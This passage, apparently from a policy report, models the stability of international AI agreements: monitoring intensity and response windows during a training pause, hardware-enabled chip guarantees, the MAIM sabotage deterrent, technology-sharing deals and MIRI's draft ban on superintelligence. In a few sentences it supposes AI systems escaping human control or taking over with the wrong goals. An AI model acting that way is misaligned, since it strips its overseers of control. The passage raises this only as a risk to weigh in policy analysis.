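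Monitoring has an intensity m, the average number of findings per month it would produce while a country was cheating. If the rival has a response window of w months, monitoring catches the cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But each country joins only if monitoring costs it less than the 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. The monitoring required reaches that limit when the window is 6.89 months. The table shows how the follower's window approaches that figure, assuming the leader can restart immediately.

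| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring that would deter cheating. Cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9, but it is not guaranteed even then, because racing is also an equilibrium throughout.

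At the minimum intensity that deters cheating, the agreement's monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, so a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared elimination would be unlikely to accept those odds. To keep the chance of success at 10% from the start, the countries would need a monitoring intensity m of about 0.19, more than three times the most that either would accept.

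The result is also sensitive to the first-mover advantage. If the payoff from an unanswered breakout rose by less than a quarter, from 3.2 to slightly more than 3.9, and the other payoffs stayed the same, the agreement could not even begin.

### What moves the date

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The date moves by the same amount if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

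The agreement can also last longer if it makes the pause more valuable. In one version, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. The pause is then safer, so both countries have less reason to abandon it, and cooperation lasts through month 25.5. Gan also suggests ending the pause earlier or requiring faster detection of cheating as it goes on.

These dates come from a scenario Gan chose and are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. He says there is no evidence to guide his values for survival and control, and the dates depend heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. The game assumes a 40% risk if both countries race, but in his simulation of the same scenario the risk is 80%. At that level, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by joining the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable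 only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, the countries have less to gain from avoiding a race, and cooperation ends at month 0.1.

The model also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats falls behind, then restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first. The follower's breakout matters only if the follower can use its lead before then.

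Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as inspectors and equipment, but not the harm from exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. If lost security from inspections also reduced each country's payoff by 0.3, the agreement would fail at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. With a reduction of more than 0.64, it would never start. More intrusive inspections might also expose more secrets, so paying for faster detection could further reduce security. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, so neither country has to wonder whether an accusation is a mistake or a pretext.

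### Why equal rivals have less time

Vaynman and Volpe treat rough parity as a reason for optimism, but in Gan's model it leaves less time to respond when someone cheats.

In the first case, the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader. Because it relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes, it catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible at Gan's normal monitoring cost, but halving that cost would reduce the window needed to 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least start.

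If the rivals are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. By the standard Gan uses for the leader and follower, the window to respond is zero and no amount of monitoring is enough. He therefore asks instead how large a cheater's lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the scale.

| Lead that would be decisive between equals | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
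|---|---|
| Any lead at all | Never |
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

So equal rivals can have an agreement if only a long lead would be decisive, but not if six months' worth of progress is enough. Even agreements that work at first stop working as both sides add chips. Parity still makes it less likely that one country already has a decisive lead when negotiations begin. But an equal rival worried about cheating has no lead to protect it, whereas a leader at least has the time its rival needs to catch up.

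### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Another approach is to build the monitoring into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed design that puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove specific facts about the chip's work, such as how much computing went into a training run, without revealing the model or its data. If the design worked, it would shorten the time needed to detect cheating and reduce how much inspections reveal.

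The same hardware could support two kinds of agreement. In the first, the chips only report, so that each state can prove it is following the rules and the others can retaliate if it stops. In the second, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that has not passed safety checks. States could change the rules only if all or most of them signed the update, and each update would expire after a few months to stop anyone from keeping an old version. A state that wanted to leave would have to find or make unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react.

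Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting violations would probably be more stable than one based on blocking them. If a state breaks a reporting agreement, its rivals can use their own chips to race as soon as they notice. But if the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them can race while its rivals' chips stay locked, and it could refuse to sign the update that would unlock those chips.

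They compare the two with a simple model in which cooperation is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. A state keeps the agreement if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first state to cheat has less than about a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep that chance well below 74%.

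The result depends mostly on the ratio of 1.5. In the earlier model of cheating, the winner got 10 and a cooperating state got 3, a ratio of about 3.3. With that ratio and the same 10% risk of catastrophe, states would cheat even if moving first gave them no advantage and each had an even chance of winning. Fast detection would therefore not be enough to prevent cheating, because it can reduce the advantage of moving first but not the size of the prize. The risk of catastrophe would have to be above 40% for the agreement to hold.

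Aarne and Petrie identify one case in which reporting alone becomes unstable and dangerous, which is when even a brief large-scale violation could bring a decisive advantage before the others respond. Chips that refuse forbidden work would then be safer. But Aarne and Petrie argue that if the chips report almost continuously, the cheater would have to gain that advantage within perhaps hours, which they did not consider plausible in April 2025.

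That estimate assumes that the other states respond as quickly as they detect a violation. If they learned of one within an hour but needed two months to reassemble a training program, the cheater would have a two-month head start. The estimate also applies only to chips in the system. A government could claim to have lost a shipment of chips and put them in a secret data center, or stockpile ordinary chips that don't report anything. Finding these could take months, as with any other secret program. Chips that block forbidden work have an advantage here, because smugglers can't use them to break the rules without defeating the hardware's safeguards.

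States would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised chip.

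Tracking chips through the supply chain could also slow the fall in the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model. Aarne and Petrie think governments could use such tracking to cap the total computing power in data centers, even without special hardware. If neither side could add chips during a pause, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling. But people or AI systems could still shorten it by finding better algorithms that do more with the existing chips.

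None of this hardware gets military AI out of the dead zone. A chip can measure how large a computation is, but the danger often depends on what someone does with the result. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could easily tell whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is delivering packages or bombs.

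## Whether threats of sabotage could replace trust

Members of an agreement who discover a breakout too late to catch up might still have time to sabotage it. In the earlier example, inspectors found a secret program one month before it became decisive, but the other members needed three months to restart their own training. If they could use that month to set the program back by more than two months, they would recover in time.

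### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on the threat of sabotage. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, concerns AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. They think a state with sole control of such a system might develop weapons that defeat even nuclear deterrence, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every leading state expects this, they argue, none will dare to race for a monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

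Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks first, as soon as it sees a rival's AI project as an imminent threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The clearest trigger it gives is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. A worried state would start with spying, go on to covert interference and cyberattacks, and physically attack data centers or their power supply only if the milder steps failed. Each step would warn the rival that a worse one could follow.

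The original paper claimed that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because leading projects are fairly easy to sabotage. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in Time by the same authors, says only that they expect MAIM to become the default as governments recognize the possibility. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. In early 2026, Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to think this way. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts did not think China was approaching a moment of profound disadvantage.

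Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough probabilities on the argument. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which could mean a war between nuclear powers.

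### Seeing the danger in time

A large AI data center is hard to hide, but outsiders can tell little from its appearance about whether the models inside are answering customers' questions or running autonomous research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but mistakes matter more when governments have a policy of attacking based on what they think they see.

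Suppose a government assesses its rival 100 times, and the rival is close to a breakout in five of them. The government's intelligence service detects 90% of the real cases but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. On average, it will raise 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. If the government attacked after every alarm, about two out of three attacks would hit a rival that was not close to a breakout. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, only about one attack in six would be a mistake. Better inspections could therefore prevent many unjustified attacks even if they caught no more cheaters.

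Attackers would also need to recognize when a project becomes dangerous. In March 2025 Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller published a critique of MAIM that warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because this point would be so hard to identify. Research is automated gradually, so a foreign government watching the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads would have to decide whether to act at the present 26% or wait for 60% or 95%. As Delaney points out, the leader could also expand in steps that each seemed too small to justify a war.

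Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a government knows whether it has attacked a power grid, while a company automating its research might cross a rival's line without knowing it, or the rival might wrongly believe the company had crossed it. Uncertainty about whether anyone has crossed the line can start a conflict neither side wanted, even though uncertainty about how a state will respond can make others cautious. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest regular talks to clarify what each side would not tolerate, which would reduce this problem.

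Estimates of the time between crossing the line and reaching superintelligence also differ. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the transition could take days or weeks, which would leave no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Delaney considers that range the most favorable for MAIM, because a faster transition could surprise China and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Mazarr doubts there will be a single transition. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. If he is right, states will have trouble deciding when to attack, but also less reason to attack.

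### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI projects are vulnerable because they depend on billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. The RAND critics reply that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The critics are probably right about destroying a whole industry, but delaying one leading project for a few months requires much less, provided that the project is concentrated in a few places and the attacker knows where they are.

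In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that a much weaker country can strike American-owned data centers, at least those near it and outside the United States. It also fits Mueller's observation that AI facilities may become targets in wars that start for other reasons.

Sabotage has to delay a project long enough to matter. Given China's present lag, a six-month delay would let it roughly catch up if the attack did not also disrupt its own work. The victim would then rebuild with better protection, and the attacker might not get a second chance. The RAND critics add that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to stop them. The threat would therefore be weakest against the most advanced project.

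Even reliable sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing AGI. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its program under threat loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. The payoffs from the earlier model of cheating show how serious this objection is. Winning is worth 10, cooperation 3, and racing without winning 1. The table shows how often sabotage must succeed to make a breakout unattractive, assuming that a breakout always succeeds unless someone sabotages it and ignoring the difference between present and future payoffs.

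| Situation | Payoff from holding back | Payoff after being sabotaged | Sabotage must succeed at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and the state loses only its program | 1 | 1 | 100% of the time |
| No agreement, and the state suffers further losses | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| An agreement, and the state loses only its program and the agreement | 3 | 1 | 78% |
| An agreement, and the state suffers further losses | 3 | 0 | 70% |

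In the first row, any chance of success makes a breakout worthwhile, as Rehman and colleagues suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a state determined to race. It would have to spend money and effort protecting its facilities, which would slow its research, and it might choose less alarming methods. Refusing every request for openness would also reveal its intentions. These disadvantages move the state toward the second row.

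An agreement makes sabotage a more effective deterrent because a state that holds back gets something in return. But sabotage must still succeed often, and success includes finding the program in time. If the members detect 90% of breakouts, their attacks must work 86% of the time to reach the 78% success rate required in the third row. If winning were worth 100 instead of 10, the required rate would rise to 98%.

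### Keeping the response limited

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect opinion to change as governments understand what is at stake, much as mutually assured destruction became normal although it would have sounded absurd in 1930. This argument could persuade third countries, but it would be much less likely to persuade the state whose data centers had just stopped working, particularly if it believed its research was peaceful.

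Delaney thinks gradual escalation could help, because a state that began with cyberattacks would leave time for negotiation before anyone fired missiles. Governments already tolerate a good deal of hacking. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, since the risk of sabotage is a deterrent either way, but they also want early attacks to communicate that the victim has crossed a line. The victim cannot understand that message if it thinks the damage was an accident or blames the wrong country. Claiming responsibility would make the message clear, but it would also put the victim's leaders under more pressure to respond.

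Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison with it does not settle whether a nuclear-armed state would limit its response to sabotage. The United States held back from striking China's nuclear program in 1964, even before China had a bomb, and today the two leading AI states can destroy each other's cities.

### When preventive attack would appeal

A policy of sabotage works only if governments would sometimes want to carry it out. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which the race to AGI could lead to a preventive war and conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms.

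To attack a rival's AGI project, a government would have to think that AGI will be decisive, that its rival will get there first, that an attack would cause a useful delay, and that it could bear the consequences. A government that expects to copy its rival's AI soon afterward has little reason to attack, and neither does one that fears nuclear retaliation. If each belief had an independent 50% chance of being present, a government would hold all four only about 6% of the time. But the beliefs are not independent, since a government that thinks AGI will be decisive will probably also accept greater risks to stop it.

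In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) concludes from a later version of the study that explaining powerful AI to policymakers could increase the danger, because the race makes war more likely if people believe in the technology. Clark still doesn't find it obvious that keeping policymakers ignorant would be better. MAIM has the same problem, because its threats become credible only when leaders believe that a rival's AI could destroy them.

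Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. This is plausible, since a state that already has AGI may have better weapons, better intelligence and less to fear from retaliation. If the finding is correct, it is a problem for MAIM, which relies on states that are behind to restrain the leader, because the leader would be more likely to use force than they would.

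### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller considers how a state can avoid being attacked. It can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to its rivals.

Protection includes active defenses, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity that lets work continue after an attack. Its main drawback is that a state pays most of the cost in advance, and some measures slow its own research. An attacker can also look for whatever the defender left exposed. Mueller counts attacks on an opponent's offensive forces as protection, because a state might try to destroy those forces before they could be used against it. Such an attack between the United States and China could start a major war.

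Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, since both countries already pay for large militaries. A government would probably believe that a missile attack on American data centers could bring a severe response. It would have more doubts about retaliation for a small or deniable attack, and a clearly stated limit might encourage attacks just short of it. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who might gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A threat strong enough to deter it might have to extend beyond AI, which would make the threat more dangerous and harder to believe.

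Reassurance changes what a rival expects to happen if it does not attack. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternative was hopeless, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. The United States could share technology, open some of its work to inspection, or deliberately leave its AI facilities vulnerable. Vulnerable facilities reassure a rival only if it believes it could damage them enough to prevent later American misbehavior. This vulnerability would also be difficult to arrange, because private companies own most of the American industry and many of its parts have substitutes. Benefits work best when they are ongoing and stop if a state misbehaves.

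These approaches conflict with one another. A state cannot make its facilities as safe as possible and also leave them open to attack as a sign of good faith. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also improve a rival's ability to attack. Preparing to retaliate can look like preparing to strike first. Mueller favors measures that interfere little with the other approaches, particularly spare capacity and a better ability to identify attackers.

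But spare capacity is harmless only if rivals are not relying on sabotage. Under MAIM, a second data center that could continue a disabled project would weaken the threat of sabotage, so a rival might see it as preparation for a breakout. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity and remote data centers among the measures a supporter of MAIM might favor. Weaker security would also help thieves and states outside any agreement.

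Work published at RAND in 2026 favors resilience over threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Both governments would also watch each other closely, keep pace in AI and prepare their societies for disruption. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

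Mazarr's approach makes sense if progress is gradual and no lead is decisive, because attacks become harder and no state needs them for protection. If a lead could be decisive, hardened facilities would make the winner impossible to stop, and states would find it harder to keep a promise not to interfere as the danger grew. The choice between hardening facilities and leaving them vulnerable therefore depends, like the AI cartel, on whether a lead could be decisive.

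### Sabotage as enforcement in a cartel

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to agreements. They argue that states will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. They present sabotage as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can build a more stable system with better verification. Delaney likewise thinks a standoff could last only with good verification, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first.

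Sabotage and a formal agreement have complementary strengths. An agreement can define a violation, reduce false alarms through inspections and make restraint more valuable. Sabotage can provide the fast response an agreement lacks when restarting a paused program would take too long. Under a pause on large training runs, if inspectors could confirm that a hidden program existed, a threat to disable it might deter a breakout that the threat of renewed racing could not.

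If an agreement relied on threats of sabotage, its members would have to stay ready to attack one another. To be able to disrupt a rival's project quickly, a state might keep secret access to the rival's networks for years. If the rival found the intrusion, it could not easily tell whether it was meant for enforcement, theft or a first strike. Inspections would make the problem worse by showing members where the best targets were. Members might then let inspectors see less, which would make false alarms more common.

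A mistaken attack would also do more damage than an ordinary dispute over compliance. A member that lost months of research despite keeping the rules would have good reason to leave and protect its next project, and others would see that compliance had not kept it safe. In the table, a member that expects attacks even when it complies gets less than 3 from cooperation, so sabotage has to succeed more often to deter it from breaking out.

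Sabotage threats could therefore support an agreement as a last resort if violations were easy to confirm and took months to yield a decisive advantage. They would be a poor substitute for verification, because states that cannot see what their rivals are doing will attack too late or for no good reason. They are also poorly suited to Vaynman and Volpe's cartel, because it allows the AGI research that sabotage would punish.

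## Agreements that could survive a large first-mover advantage

If the assumption behind the AI cartel fails and the first state to build a sufficiently advanced AI could eliminate its rivals, threats of later punishment would not deter a state that expected to win. An agreement could still survive if cheating endangered the cheater too, if members gained much more from cooperating, or if the rules made a breakout slow and hard to hide.

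### When winning could destroy the winner

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to people who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to increase that state's power very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The paper then argues that a race for something this powerful would threaten even the state that won.

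If a state raced to build AGI first, its rivals might attack before it finished. If they held back, the state might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, overpower a superpower's armed forces. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to seize power at home.

Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely where being first is decisive, because AI would have to improve so quickly that methods for controlling it might not keep up. They take no position on how likely it is overall. Their argument is convincing for an autonomous system that can outthink whole armies, but less so for a narrower breakthrough, such as software that finds every mobile launcher in satellite images. Such software could help disarm a rival without being able to threaten its owner. The danger of a coup also may not restrain a ruler who expects to hold the power.

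The earlier model of cheating shows how large the danger has to be. Cooperation is worth 30. A state that cheats gets 5 at once, and with a 50% chance of eliminating its rival it can expect another 49.5 from all later periods. If a catastrophe wipes out those later gains with probability r, cheating is worth

5 + 49.5(1 − r).

This falls to 30 when r is about 50%. The state keeps the agreement only if it thinks a breakout has about an even chance of ending in catastrophe.

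That figure assumes catastrophe is worth zero, the same as elimination by a rival. A government that considered human extinction much worse than defeat would hold back at a lower risk. The last column of the table values catastrophe at −50 in every later period, the same as severe nuclear retaliation in the earlier model.

| Chance that cheating eliminates the rival | Risk that deters cheating if catastrophe is worth 0 | Risk that deters cheating if catastrophe is worth −50 per period |
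|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 49% | 5% |
| 100% | 72% | 12% |

Most expert estimates of the danger fall below the figures in the middle column but reach those in the last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei. Restraint would therefore depend less on whether governments believed the experts than on how they compared extinction with conquest. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who feared that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere and thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. They do not assume that governments think this way, and a government that considered the two outcomes equally bad would show restraint only at the higher figures in the middle column.

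Several smaller dangers could add up to a large one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five, including takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. It argues that these rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If five independent risks were 13% each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 50%. But a state deciding whether to cheat should count only the danger that its cheating would add, because some of these risks would exist anyway.

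### Why fear is a weak foundation

An agreement that rests on fear weakens when one government becomes less afraid. Suppose the real risk is 60%, but a government believes its own safety researchers have halved it. It will value a breakout at about 40, which is more than the 30 it gets from cooperating. The member that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to cheat, so the agreement holds only if even that member thinks a breakout is too dangerous.

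Progress in safety causes a similar problem. Research during a pause might make superintelligence much less dangerous to build without making the advantage of building it first any less decisive. Members would then have less reason to wait, and each would know that the others also had less reason to wait.

A cautious state must also allow for an incautious rival. If each period of cooperation carries a 5% risk that the rival breaks out and either wins or destroys everyone, cooperation is worth 20.7 instead of 30. The risk of catastrophe needed to deter the cautious state from breaking out then rises from about 50% to 68%.

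Katzke and Futerman give an example with the same logic. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5% would make waiting safer. If American researchers then cut the risk of losing control to 3%, building would look safer again.

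Katzke and Futerman still think restraint is achievable, because they see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect.

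That low threshold comes from assuming that racing alone is nearly as bad as racing together. If the lone racer got 9, each state would need to be at least 50% sure that the other would hold back. If the lone racer got more than 10, a state would race however much it trusted its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, describe its advocates as believing roughly this, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. The two sides disagree mainly about what a lone winner would get.

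### Sharing technology to keep a rival out of the race

Members could also make cooperation more valuable by sharing the benefits of AI. If sharing raised each state's payoff from 3 to 4 per period, the agreement could survive a 32% chance that cheating would eliminate the rival, up from 20%. To survive a 50% chance, the agreement would need to give each state about 5.5, or 11 in total, which is more than the 10 a sole winner gets. In that case, sharing alone would be enough only if two states could get more from AI together than one could get alone. But sharing may also reduce the chance of elimination, because a rival with similar AI is harder to defeat.

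*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a leader shares technology and the laggard stays out of the race. Both states can do research, which brings discoveries at unpredictable times and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. At some unknown level of knowledge, one of them reaches transformative AI, the paper's term for a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. From then on, the winner gains and the loser suffers in every period.

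Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state is trying new things.

A deal often works only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind prefers to race because its chance of winning is good enough. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race and stops sharing.

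Higher stakes can help this kind of agreement. In the same example, losing reduces a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction is only 1, the leader won't share at any gap, because it doesn't fear a race enough. So some bargains can survive a large first-mover advantage, as long as the leader is afraid of losing and the laggard is pessimistic about winning.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader makes regular payments, the gap grows until the laggard can't catch up, and the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will resume racing while it can still threaten the leader, and a leader that foresees that won't pay in the first place. If the leader instead makes a single large payment at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough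 to threaten the leader for as long as the deal lasts.

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the deal survives without monitoring of one side. A laggard may not cheat if the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents would do serious harm, because the deal gives it the leader's discoveries. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share something on a fixed schedule instead.

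Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected to being permanently denied what others could keep, and from the second half of 1967 the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of these countries were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers had reason to make concessions to them. The inducement carried a risk, because some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

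The comparison with the treaty has a serious limit. Countries that gave up the bomb expected to survive without it, often under an ally's protection. In the model, the laggard knowingly lets the leader win, and its only alternative is to do research. A real laggard that expected the winner to eliminate it might attack or sabotage the leader, as earlier models of preventive war predict. The leader also stops sharing when it matters most, keeping the final discovery for itself.

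### Whether a winner would keep its promise to share

A leader could promise to share AGI itself after building it, which raises the commitment problem again. The leader might keep its word if it had become so rich that it would lose little by sharing, but its rivals would have to risk their survival on that.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that an AI model is software, so anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. If the leader gave its rival each new model, neither would fall behind, but the leader would give up its chance to dominate. They acknowledge that a government could share an inferior model and secretly keep a better one.

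One proposal is a joint laboratory that would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, hire the best researchers from both countries and receive both governments' AI investment. Each country would get its own version of every model. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with a ten-thousandth of the other's chips could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

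This arrangement deals with the commitment problem better than a promise does, because both countries would have the AI and the chips to run it from the first day. Neither would have to depend on the other's generosity later. But if the United States has 16 times as much of this computing power as China, equality would require it to hand over nearly half of its supply or help China build a great deal more.

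The laboratory would protect both countries only while it remained the best in the world. Its researchers would go home with everything they had learned there, and either government could use that knowledge in a secret laboratory of its own. Gan's model suggests that equal rivals have the least time to respond to such a project. Both governments would therefore still need to look for hidden data centers, much as they would under a ban.

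Goldstein and Salib reject a ban because it would sacrifice enormous benefits in science, medicine and wealth. A joint laboratory would keep those benefits and reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but the two governments could still make a technical mistake and lose control of the AI.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban is the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban could last for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely.

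The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many. Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to put them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

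The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or easier to train. It describes this ban as regrettable but necessary for the limits on computing to hold, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a training run at the 10²² threshold could match one at 10²⁴ today. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor their workplaces. This may be practical for the leading companies, which employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, but less so for a small group working on a new method with ordinary computers.

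In the agreement MIRI describes, members would punish violations first with sanctions, then with steps that include cyberattacks and seizing or destroying hardware. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large chip clusters, and the other members could still act against it afterward if it tried to build superintelligence.

Outsiders would find it hard to race because few companies can make the necessary hardware. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies dominate the supply of fast memory. A coalition that included China, the United States and their close allies could deny new chips to almost everyone else, whose existing chips would slowly wear out. MIRI concedes that better algorithms outside the coalition could eventually undo this advantage.

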